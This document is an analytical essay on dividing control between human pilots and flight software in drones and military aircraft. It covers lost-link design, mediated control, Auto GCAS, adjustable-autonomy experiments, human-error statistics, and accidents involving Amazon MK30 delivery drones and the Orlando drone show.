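If the drone's propulsion is failing, DroneUp expects the pilot to guide it to a nearby landing zone by clicking points on a map. The pilot has a lot of control but still gives only high-level commands, and the autopilot flies between the points.

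### How a stick could make things worse

Remote pilots lack the sensations of a pilot on board, and Wing's supervisors would be worse off than most because they have no picture from the drone. To hand-fly a Hummingbird, they would need a live camera, a fast and reliable video link and regular practice. With a half-second delay between the camera and the motors, a drone at cruising speed would move 13 metres before responding to what the pilot saw. Live video would also let strangers look into gardens, which Wing can currently rule out.

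This is a good reason not to add a control stick to Wing's current system. It is less convincing for a bridge inspector, who already has a camera and practice at flying, and has only one aircraft to fly.

Manual input can also be dangerous. A drone stays upright by running some motors faster than others, and each motor has a limit. Consider a small drone with four motors, each of which can produce 10 newtons of thrust and needs to produce 5 to hover. A gust tips the drone, and the stabiliser commands 9 newtons from each of the two motors on the low side and 1 from each of the other two. If the pilot's stick command adds 3 newtons to each low-side motor, those motors would need to produce 12 newtons each, which is more than they can. The drone has to give up part of the pilot's command or part of the correction that is keeping it upright.

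For this reason, Inspired Flight Technologies' *Temporary Loss of Aircraft Control in Manual Mode* tells pilots whose drone lurches out of control to centre the sticks. If the drone is flying a programmed mission, the company's *Temporary Loss of Aircraft Control in Auto Mode* tells the pilot to switch to a mode that holds position, because automated manoeuvring can also reduce the drone's ability to recover. Both documents advise stopping the manoeuvres, whether the pilot or the autopilot is making them, and both still rely on the pilot to fly the drone home gently by hand.

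Removing manual controls does not eliminate human error, since people can still give the wrong high-level command. Lamprecht warns that "Land in Place" takes effect as soon as the pilot confirms it, so the pilot must first check that the ground is clear. Lamprecht also warns that nobody can cancel "Fly To" after confirming it. DroneUp warns in the Click to Fly procedure that changing altitude between points could destroy the aircraft. Still, a person clicking "hold" has far fewer ways to go wrong than a person steering continuously, and a designer can test each command in advance.

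### Testing behaviour that every aircraft shares

Pilots differ, and the same pilot may fly worse when tired. Identical drones running the same software should respond to the same inputs in much the same way, so a test of one is evidence about all of them.

Tests can provide a lot of evidence about how reliable flight software is. Suppose the software has a fixed chance *p* of failing in each encounter with another aircraft. The chance of no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were larger than about 3/*n*, this chance would be less than 5%. After 30,000 encounters without a failure, testers could therefore be fairly confident that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. A pilot may meet only a handful of real emergencies in a career, far too few to estimate the pilot's failure rate this way.

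Zipline makes a version of this argument for its detect-and-avoid system. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* explains that microphones on the company's older drones pick up aircraft up to two miles away in any direction. Zipline's *Making aviation history, the FAA enables drone delivery at scale* says that the company tested the system in tens of thousands of encounters with aircraft, but does not give the number of failures, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. ALPA and an association of agricultural pilots argued that Zipline had not shown the system to be as safe as ground observers. The FAA disagreed and let Zipline fly without ground observers.

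Test results also go out of date when software changes. Wing updates its flight-planning software every month, according to the FAA assessment, and results from the old version apply to the new one only as far as the two behave the same way. The FAA recognises this problem in its certification criteria, under which a failure during flight testing can reset the count of test hours to zero if the fix requires enough redesign.

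Uniformity also carries a risk, because a software flaw can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a pilot's bad habit endangers only the aircraft that pilot flies. The two Amazon drones that reportedly hit the same crane boom within minutes of each other may be an example.

### The lost-link argument

The strongest technical argument against relying on a stick concerns lost links. It goes like this:

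1. Every radio link fails sometimes. When the aircraft is out of sight, the people responsible for it then have no other way to control it.
2. The aircraft keeps flying during the outage. Somebody or something has to decide whether it carries on, turns back or lands, and only the software can.
3. The software must therefore be able to bring the aircraft to a safe state, such as a landing on an empty field, from any point in the flight.
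4. The link may fail just after something else has gone wrong, such as a motor, so the software has to cope with that too.
5. Whatever the aircraft can do alone with the link down, it can also do with the link up, when a supervisor presses a button. The stick cannot be its last defence.

The FAA criteria for the Hummingbird require the third step. If the link fails, the drone must "automatically and immediately" carry out a safe, predetermined action, which may be to continue flying, circle, land or end the flight. Wing must also show through tests that the drone stays under control and inside its permitted area after other probable failures, including failures of propulsion and satellite positioning. The criteria do not explicitly require tests of two failures together, so the fourth step is stricter.

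The argument is sound, but it shows only that a stick cannot be the last defence. It might still be a useful earlier one. Suppose that in a million flights the link fails on 1,000, and on 100 a sensor develops a fault that the software does not notice. If the two are unrelated, they coincide only about once in ten million flights. A stick is useless during the outages, but the link would be working during nearly all of the sensor faults, so a person could intervene.

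A lost link is also unusually easy for software to recognise. When messages stop arriving, a timer runs out and the emergency routine begins. An unnoticed sensor fault gives no such signal. If the position estimate is wrong by 30 metres, a delivery drone may descend over a neighbour's pond, and the lost-link routine will not start because the link still works. Successful tests of that routine therefore provide no evidence about how the drone would handle a sensor fault. If the supervisor noticed the error and ordered the drone home, it would navigate back using the same faulty estimate.

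It is much less obvious that a control stick would help. Wing's supervisor would also see the drone's dot in the wrong place, and so would have no reason to touch any control. A camera picture would show the pond, and "pause" would then be enough to stop the drop. Manna's check before each delivery and DroneUp's video address this fault better than a stick without a camera view would. The exception is Pilot Institute's case of a drone that has lost its position estimate altogether and is drifting.

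According to the FAA's summary of its comments, ALPA wanted more human control over the Hummingbird, with pilots able to reroute the drone and another person able to intervene as a backup. A reroute command would meet the first request without manual controls. The backup would help only if that person could see something the pilot could not.

### What supervision saves

The commercial case for supervision is that it needs fewer people. If Wing reached the limits in its Houston plan, 75 sites would each make 400 deliveries a day, for a total of 30,000, or 2,000 an hour over a 15-hour day. If the average flight lasted ten minutes, about 333 drones would be in the air at any moment, and each would need its own pilot if flown by hand. With 20 drones per person, the limit the FAA assumed for the Hummingbird, 17 people could supervise them all.

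Zipline offers its supervisors $34 to $45 an hour. At those wages, a pilot who flew six ten-minute deliveries an hour would cost $5.67 to $7.50 per delivery, while a supervisor who kept 20 drones constantly in the air would cost 28 to 38 cents. Real costs would be higher for both, since orders come in bursts and people need breaks, but the difference could determine whether a company can offer delivery at all for an order as small as a burrito.

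These figures show that one pilot per aircraft is expensive, but that alone doesn't justify denying manual controls to someone supervising 20 drones. In the inspection interface built by Xu and colleagues, an operator could hand-fly one drone while the others flew autonomously. The safety objection to doing this in a delivery control room is that nobody would be properly watching the other 19 drones. The commercial objection is the price of the video links and flying practice.

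Companies tend to mix the two kinds of reason. Zipline quotes one of its managers as saying that putting operators at hundreds or thousands of separate sites would be "less safe" and also "an enormous expenditure of resources and energy". The cost is easy to believe. The manager gives no evidence for the safety claim, which in any case concerns where supervisors sit, not whether they have manual controls. In *A rule for the future* (2025), Nagle welcomes the plan to move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, saying that it reflects how Wing already works and will let the system grow nationally, but neither is a reason to think that flights would be safer.

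One argument for cheap supervision is that it could indirectly improve safety. Wing aims to pose less risk to the public than ground transport does, but if deliveries cost too much, customers will drive to the shop instead. The argument holds only if the drones are safer than the car trips they replace and people give up those trips rather than just ordering more.

Safety and cost can also conflict. The case against manual controls depends on sensors and software doing what a pilot's eyes would have done. Yet Nagle also opposes a blanket requirement, in certain areas, for drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Wing argues that safety data do not support the requirement, that it would be too expensive and technically difficult for small drones, and that the extra weight might increase the overall risk. Wing may be right about the weight, but an aircraft that does not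 broadcast will not appear on the supervisor's ADS-B map, and without a camera feed the supervisor cannot otherwise see it from the control room.

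## The case for dividing authority decision by decision

Supporters of the third view would assign each decision separately to the person or the software, depending on how long it can wait and which of them has the better information.

In the medicine delivery, the supervisor should decide whether to launch into a rising wind, because the clinic may ring to say that the patient can wait until tomorrow, and that call doesn't reach the drone. A cable across the garden leaves only a second or two to react, and the drone's sensors are metres from it, so software should steer round it. People on a picnic blanket are a harder case. The supervisor would probably recognise them more reliably than the software, but only after the picture has arrived and only while looking at it. A designer can change who should decide by making the drone hover, which gives the supervisor time to look.

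Nearly everyone in the dispute already divides authority to some extent, if only by letting software control the motors. Dividing it gets difficult when a person and the software can both act on the same decision and would do different things.

### Mediated control

In mediated control, software treats a person's input as a request and checks it against limits before the aircraft moves. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, designed such a system for small drones that take orders by voice, gesture or on-screen button. They were worried about operators who cannot see well, are distracted, or have lost track of where the drone is.

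Suppose an operator wants a drone hovering near a hillside to move a little to the right. The operator first sends a pairing request that includes their own position. The drone turns to face them, confirms the pairing, and changes from normal autonomy to an "armed" mode in which it will accept requests. The software records its position and heading as an anchor. "Right" always means the operator's right, so the drone, which is facing them, will have to move to its own left. The request then goes through these steps:

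1. The speech recogniser listens only for a fixed list of phrases and matches the sound to "go right". If its confidence is too low, nothing happens.
2. A planner turns the request into a sideways move of at most one metre, below a set speed. The limit for a move up or down is half a metre.
3. A safety check predicts the path. It tests the clearance from terrain and obstacles, the distance from other drones' predicted paths, the size and speed of the move, and whether the data on position, terrain and neighbours are reliable and recent enough.
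4. If the hillside is 2.6 metres away and the minimum clearance is 2 metres, a full metre is too far. The software shortens the move along the same line until it passes the check, at 0.6 metres.
5. The drone moves while the checks continue. If another drone comes too close, it stops and holds its position, and returns to the anchor when that is safe.

If the operator then repeats "go right", no move is short enough to pass, so the software blocks the request. In open air, ten requests would take the drone ten metres. Nelson and colleagues also confine the drone to a sphere around the anchor, for example one with a five-metre radius. The anchor moves with every new command, so the sphere can limit how far the drone travels if a single move goes wrong, but not how far the operator can send it over many commands.

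The team tested a prototype in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. When they added obstacles to the simulated scene, the software stopped or shortened the drone's moves as intended. They tested gesture recognition only at close range in ideal conditions, and the model does not yet account for wind, satellite-positioning drift or delays in the link. The experiment shows that the logic can work, but not how often it would wrongly refuse a request outdoors.

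The roles can also be reversed, so that software proposes and a person checks. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a system for search and rescue and for monitoring industrial sites. Language models break an order such as "Move drone 5 to the main building" into smaller tasks, and conventional software works out the coordinates and motion. The operator previews the result, and no drone moves until they approve it. The team has demonstrated the system in live control of ground and aerial robots, but the position paper gives no error rates. Asking for approval suits a decision about where to search next, which can wait a few seconds, but it would take too long for a decision about the cable.

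### Protective override

A protective override leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in late 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they are disoriented or distracted, or when a hard turn has made them black out, in which case a warning cannot help them.

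Three requirements govern when the system acts, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which comes from a group writing open-source versions. In order of priority, they are:

1. **Do no harm.** If the software cannot verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground.
2. **Do not interfere.** It stays inactive unless a collision is imminent. Pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them.
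3. **Avoid ground collisions.** This comes last, so in doubtful cases the software does nothing.

To detect an imminent collision, a monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its escape at that moment. Engineers build the prediction from simulations or test flights of the same manoeuvre, as the FAA VAIL Project explains. The monitor compares the path with a stored map of ground heights. The pilot keeps control until the escape would barely clear the ground. A controller then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

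A rough calculation shows how late that is. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is approximately

*height lost = V² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g)*

where *V* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *n* the strength of the pull in g, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull costs about 213 metres. If rolling level takes a second first, the jet loses another 125 metres, for a total of nearly 340. With a 50-metre safety margin, the software would leave the pilot alone at 500 metres and take over at about 390. Less than a second separates those two heights, so there is no time to ask for consent.

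The system has a good record, with 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

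These saves are much better evidence than anecdotes about remote pilots rescuing drones. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and the jet headed for the ground. The software began the recovery, and the pilot woke up in time to pull harder. There is little need to guess what would have happened without the software. The FAA VAIL Project also credits the system with more than eight years without such a crash in an F-16. That claim is less secure, because it depends on how investigators classify a crash in which the system was off or had disabled itself.

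The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israel's F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

NASA has flown a version of the fighter system on a small remotely piloted aircraft, so the method works at that scale. But delivery drones would also need sensors to detect obstacles, because a stored map of ground heights will not include a crane that arrived last week. Every false detection could trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre, which makes the "do not interfere" requirement harder to meet.

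### Adjustable autonomy

Under adjustable autonomy, software's share of the work changes during the flight as the person becomes busier or the risk rises. The designer needs a rule for when control should shift between the person and the software.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, derive one mathematically. Suppose the software is in control. Let Δ be the expected loss that the person would avoid by taking over, *h* the cost of the takeover in attention and risk, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Overriding is worthwhile when

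*p × Δ ≥ h*

If a takeover costs the equivalent of $10 and succeeds 80% of the time, it is worthwhile only if success would save at least $12.50. If a poor link cuts the chance of success to 25%, the threshold rises to $40. Control should return to the software only if the gain exceeds the switching costs on both sides, which stops it from flipping back and forth over small differences. Banik and Hovakimyan tried the rule on numerical examples, including a simulated vehicle following a lane. The rule is a clear way to state the problem, but a drone operator would still have to estimate Δ, which the other two camps disagree about.

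Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied the handoff of tasks between pilots and software. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators sat at a desktop simulator and did four tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights, answering radio calls and balancing fuel between tanks. Software could take over any of the tasks, performing them about as well as a novice. It estimated workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose too high, the software offered to take a task or simply took it. When the estimate fell too low, it offered to hand a task back or simply did so.

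In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the software made the handoff and the aviator could not refuse. The "transparent" display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds, which the "opaque" display left out. Every aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations. The researchers occasionally froze the screen and asked the aviator what was happening.

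| Average result | Opaque, voluntary | Opaque, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Transparent, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what is on screen (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Score on the radio task | 62 | 48 | 77 | 41 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 62.2 |

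Aviators understood the situation considerably better when they had agreed to the handoffs, and they did better on the radio task. They also trusted the automation more, judging by where they looked. When the software was running the fuel task with the transparent display, they spent 33% of their viewing time on that task under forced handoffs but only 14% under voluntary ones. The one advantage of forced handoffs was that aviators were slightly better at reporting what was on the screen at that moment.

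The findings about the display are much less clear. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend opaque displays for busy phases of flight. Their averages only partly support these conclusions. Aviators understood the situation better without the panel, but with it they were better at managing multiple tasks, responding to the lights and predicting what came next, and they rated their workload about the same. The researchers reversed the sign of several performance scores before the analysis, which may explain the mismatch. The study is fair evidence for voluntary handoffs, but it does not settle which display is better.

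It also avoids one of the hardest parts of adjustable autonomy, measuring workload. The software could calculate workload because the simulation was scripted. In a real control room, it would have to infer workload from signals such as heart rate and eye movements, which the researchers consider currently too noisy to rely on.

### Who has control?

Dividing authority creates a risk of mode confusion, in which a person believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 thought the autothrottle was maintaining their speed as they approached San Francisco, but it was in a mode that did not control speed. The airliner slowed and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

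The Army study comes close to measuring this problem, because its test of understanding included a question about which tasks the software had run in the previous round. To address the problem, Vogl and colleagues would let people consent to handoffs and allow forced ones only in emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear explanation and a quick way to take control back. Nelson and colleagues rely on visible signals, since a drone that has turned to face its operator is probably taking commands from them. Neither team has tested its remedy on a real aircraft. Auto GCAS has a simpler defence that has been tested in service on F-16s. It takes over for one short, distinctive manoeuvre and then stops.

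### When the limit is wrong

Software can also stop a person from doing the right thing. An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor to detect whether the nose was too high. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and the function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

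Mediated control has a similar weakness, because it can block a supervisor's request when human help would be most valuable. The safety check designed by Nelson and colleagues blocks a request when the drone's estimate of its position is too uncertain. It would therefore block requests in Pilot Institute's case of a drone that has lost satellite positioning and is drifting. A supervisor who saw the drone approaching a power line might say "go left" and get no response.

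Auto GCAS has the opposite default. When it cannot verify its sensors, it switches itself off and leaves the pilot in control. This makes sense in a fighter with a pilot on board, but less so in a drone whose supervisor has no camera view. A designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of fault, whether the person or the software is likely to be better informed.

The engineers who flight-tested an early version of Auto GCAS began by letting pilots override every limit, because pilots insisted on having the final say, but they later changed their minds. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes one of them, Mark Skoog, as saying that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height because of an override lasting 0.3 seconds. F-16s in service do have a pilot override, so the Air Force has accepted some loss of protection in return for human authority.

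### More states to test

A system that divides authority can be in more states than one that doesn't, and testers have to consider them all. The drone Nelson and colleagues designed has six modes, nine commands, and a safety check with four parts, each of which can pass or fail. That makes 6 × 9 × 2⁴ = 864 combinations, not counting wind or a failing link. Many are impossible, but somebody has to show that they are. Adjustable autonomy also multiplies the states. If either side can do each of four tasks, there are 16 ways to divide the work, and with ten tasks there are 1,024.

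Nelson and colleagues reply that a separate safety check makes the problem manageable, because if it catches every unsafe move, testers don't need to try every way the software might mishear an operator. The team has also written down what must be true before, during and after each manoeuvre, so that engineers can eventually verify the software mathematically. So far they have built the prototype by hand, without that verification.

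The designers of Auto GCAS kept the number of states small by giving the F-16 only one escape manoeuvre. According to the FAA VAIL Project, slower civil aircraft will need at least three, because they climb less well and may have to turn away from high ground. Even with a single manoeuvre, the F-16 programme took about five years to go from its first test flights in 2009 to regular service.

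## Whether software or human pilots crash more

A fair test would compare crashes per flight among similar drones doing the same job, some flown by people and others by software. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest comparison arose by chance in the 2000s, when two branches of the US military flew related drones but landed them differently.

### Predators and Shadows

The Air Force's Predator was a propeller-driven drone about as big as a light aeroplane, and its crews landed it by hand. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes how a team at Kandahar in Afghanistan launched the aircraft over a local radio link, handed control to pilots in Nevada by satellite, and took it back for the landing. The Army had its own version of the Predator, called the Sky Warrior, and a much smaller drone, the Shadow. Both took off and landed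 without human control.

John Young, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, preferred the Army's method. According to a military blog post, *no robot in the loop here* (2009), he was annoyed that the Air Force had declined to fit its Predators with automatic landing, which might have prevented dozens of crashes. A spokesman later said the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the most expensive category. Human error accounted for 36% of the losses, or about 23 aircraft, and about 15% "of the total" were destroyed while landing.

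If the spokesman meant 15% of the 65 losses, that is about ten aircraft, and even perfect automatic landing would not have prevented the other 55 or so crashes. If the spokesman meant 15% of the 195 aircraft bought, that is 29, nearly half of all the losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut Predator losses by 25%, or about 16 of the 65, which falls between those two figures.

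The blog post adds that the Army lost fewer of its automatically landed drones. But Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the Pentagon's spokesman had no Army data to compare, so the comparison has figures for only one side.

Even with better figures, differences between the Predator and the Shadow would complicate the comparison. Predators flew long missions under satellite control, while Shadows stayed within radio range of their ground stations. The military also sorts mishaps by cost, so the loss of a cheap Shadow could fall into a lower class than the loss of a Predator, and a count of Class A mishaps alone would favour the Army. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Herz, who studied Predator accidents for a doctorate, told the Associated Press that the Air Force had sent pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Hurried training may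 therefore have caused some of the crashes that seem to be evidence against hand-flying.

Although the Shadow lands automatically, the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributed 40% of its mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, a larger share than in the previous three years. Shadow flying fell from 77,286 hours in 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021, while the rate of medium-cost mishaps nearly doubled. Lack of practice is one possible reason for the increase. If so, skill decay affects people who supervise automatic flights as well as people who fly by hand.

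Automatic landing would probably have saved some aircraft, based on the Predator figures, but those figures do not show that software crashes less often than people overall.

### What "human error" counts

Since rates are so scarce, people often quote the share of crashes that investigators blame on humans. It varies remarkably. Adams (2005), a trade journalist, collected several early estimates, and later ones widen the range:

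| Aircraft and period | Share involving human error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US military drones, Defense Department study of 2003 | 17% | Adams |
| Military drones, other early studies | 34–51% | Adams |
| 221 accidents in four US services, 1994–2003 | 60.2% | Adams |
| Predators, 2003–2006 | 71% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Predators lost from 1994 to early 2009 | 36% | *no robot in the loop here* |
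| Army Shadows, fiscal 2019–2021 | 40% | U.S. Army |

The figures vary partly because studies count human factors differently. The study of 221 accidents included every case in which human factors were present, while other studies included only cases where they were the cause. The Pentagon's spokesman said that many of the Predator errors were "attributable to ground station problems", so a badly designed screen could count as a pilot's mistake.

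Even a consistent figure for the share of mishaps caused by human error would not show whether software or human pilots crash more, because that share can rise while pilots fly as well as before. If a drone has 40 mechanical failures and 10 pilot errors per 100,000 hours, people cause 20% of the mishaps. If better engines then cut the mechanical failures to 10, the human share rises to 50%. Something like this happened to the Predator. By 2006 its mishap rate had more than halved and mechanical failures had become much rarer, and investigators found human error in most of the remaining mishaps.

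There is even less evidence on civil drones. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *Mind Over Drone*, argue that human limits are among the largest causes of drone incidents. Their main figure is the same 60.2%, which comes from military aircraft that crashed between 1994 and 2003. They also cite nearly 700 drone reports in NASA's incident-reporting system, which receives about 18 a month. These reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because they are voluntary and nobody counts the hand-flown flights that end without incident.

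Individual accidents can at least show what went wrong and whether a pilot with manual controls could have prevented it. Investigators have described several failures of automated civil drones in some detail.

### Two drones that thought they had landed

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 has six propellers for vertical flight and cruises like a plane. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, the first drone had made a practice delivery and was 217 feet (66 metres) above its landing pad when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

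The drones measured their height with lidar, which bounces laser pulses off the ground. When false readings indicated that the aircraft had already landed, the software switched the motors off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gave the probable cause of one crash as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's copy of the entry, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

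Amazon's previous model had two squat switches as a backup, metal prongs under the body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. The software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. At 66 metres, neither switch would have been pressed, so the lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Its spokesperson called it "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, and told Bloomberg that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

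Sensing and software failed here, and a pilot could have done very little once the motors stopped. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds. In that time the pilot would have had to notice the problem, override the software's false detection of a landing, and restart six motors. A pilot who had flown the whole landing by hand might have avoided the crash, but only if the manual mode did not use the same height reading. Someone could also have kept the second drone in the air while engineers investigated the first crash, although it would eventually have had to land using the faulty software.

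These were test flights, and Amazon says it designs its tests to push the aircraft to their limits. In February 2025, for example, employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to test its emergency landing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classes the outcome as a collision. Crashes in tests like that are weak evidence of how often a delivery drone crashes in normal service.

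### The crane in Arizona

The two MK30s that hit a crane in Tolleson on 1 October 2025 were on commercial flights. The NTSB's factual accounts, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and its companion, NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), make it possible to follow the morning closely:

- **05:30.** A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from Amazon's launch site.
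- **06:58.** Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop, as it does twice a day, and sees no obstruction.
- **07:30 to 08:00.** The crane goes up, reaching about 197 feet (60 metres).
- **09:49.** A drone cruising at a planned height of about 200 feet hits it. The crane operator stops work to see what has happened.
- **09:56.** A second drone leaves the launch site.
- **09:58.** It hits the same crane.

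The survey missed the crane because it had not yet been put up, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The drones' sensors then failed to prevent the two collisions, either because they missed the boom or because the software did not respond in time. Amazon said it was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", and added more visual inspections for cranes, according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. That confidence is hard to reconcile with two collisions, unless Amazon never expected the drones to detect a crane while cruising. Amazon describes the MK30's perception system as "best-in-class", according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*.

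A pilot might have saved the first drone. It flew east for 55 seconds before the impact, in daylight with ten miles of visibility. Someone steering it through a good forward camera would have had a fair chance of seeing the crane, which someone watching a map could not have seen.

Preventing the second crash required no flying skill. The drone took off more than seven minutes after the first collision, so a supervisor who knew an aircraft had gone down could have cancelled the launch. AOPA's suspicion of a systemic problem therefore seems right, but the problem lay at least partly in how the company ran its flights.

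### Cables over gardens

Amazon's drones have also hit overhead cables. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, caught a propeller on an internet cable as it climbed out of a customer's garden. It made an automatic emergency landing and nobody was hurt. An Amazon spokesperson said, "This was not a crash," according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable near Detroit while climbing away from a delivery, lost a propeller and fell on a neighbour's garage.

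The Detroit customer, Jim Brennan, saw the collision coming. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," he told a local television station, in an account WSVN carried. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did." Brennan was watching from the garden, with no training and no controls. A supervisor with the same view could have ordered the drone to hold, then moved it sideways with a high-level command or a stick. A pilot was watching the drone, according to the head of an airspace-software company quoted in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, but it still hit the cable. The executive thought the remedy was probably more detection on the aircraft.

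The cause of another crash is less clear. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* describes an MK30 that hit a block of flats in Richardson in February 2026. A resident who filmed it thought it had moved slowly towards the building before hitting it. If so, someone watching the drone might have had time to stop it.

### The Orlando drone show

The worst injury among these accidents happened at a light show. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, under one pilot. Software flew them all along choreographed paths. Some collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, injuring him so badly that he needed open-heart surgery.

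Before the show, about five drones at first did not accept their launch data, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 drones onto the network about five minutes before showtime, and restarted the fleet. Two still showed faults, so the crew removed them. At lift-off the drones did not rise in even layers, because nobody had sent them the file with their final flight paths.

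The final report, published in September 2026, found more mistakes in the setup, which WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) lists. The pilot had put the centre of the show about 5 metres from where it should have been, which caused the system to assign drones to the wrong paths. When the pilot adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The pilot had also entered the show's heading about 7 degrees wrong, and an error of that size shifts a drone that is 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Altogether, the show ended up about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

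A geofence, or virtual boundary, should have limited the damage. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced how far a drone could stray outside its area from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting.

The pilot had run about 300 shows in three years. After losing control of 43 drones, the pilot let the rest continue, because pausing the show and bringing hundreds of aircraft down across one another's paths seemed more dangerous. That may have been a sound judgement, and the remaining drones landed safely. The decision would have made no difference to the boy, because nobody could have picked out the drone that hit him from 500 and steered it away within a few seconds. It was in the air for less than a minute and reached 66 miles an hour as it fell from 138 feet (42 metres), according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

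The pilot told investigators that more time beforehand, "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback", and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show correctly, and the FAA suspended a pilot's licence for safety violations at the show. Sky Elements accepted the findings and admitted that its procedures "were not followed that night". It has since locked the flight settings and now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones.

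The Orlando crash would count as human error, although software flew every drone. The software followed its setup and had no check strong enough to reject a faulty one. Automation had moved the opportunity for human error from the flight to the preparations, where a single wrong number could affect hundreds of aircraft.

### Races against champions

Software has beaten some of the best human pilots at drone racing, in which pilots wear video goggles and steer small, very fast multirotors through a series of gates. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a drone with a learned controller, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest lap. Swift used its own camera and motion sensors, and had practised mostly in simulation. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single forward-facing camera, beat three former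 champions in a knockout in Abu Dhabi at speeds of up to about 96 kilometres an hour.

These victories weaken the argument that people should hand-fly drones because they are more skilful. On a course it has practised, software can steer more precisely and react faster than an expert, so a supervisor's flying skill is unlikely to be the reason to keep a human.

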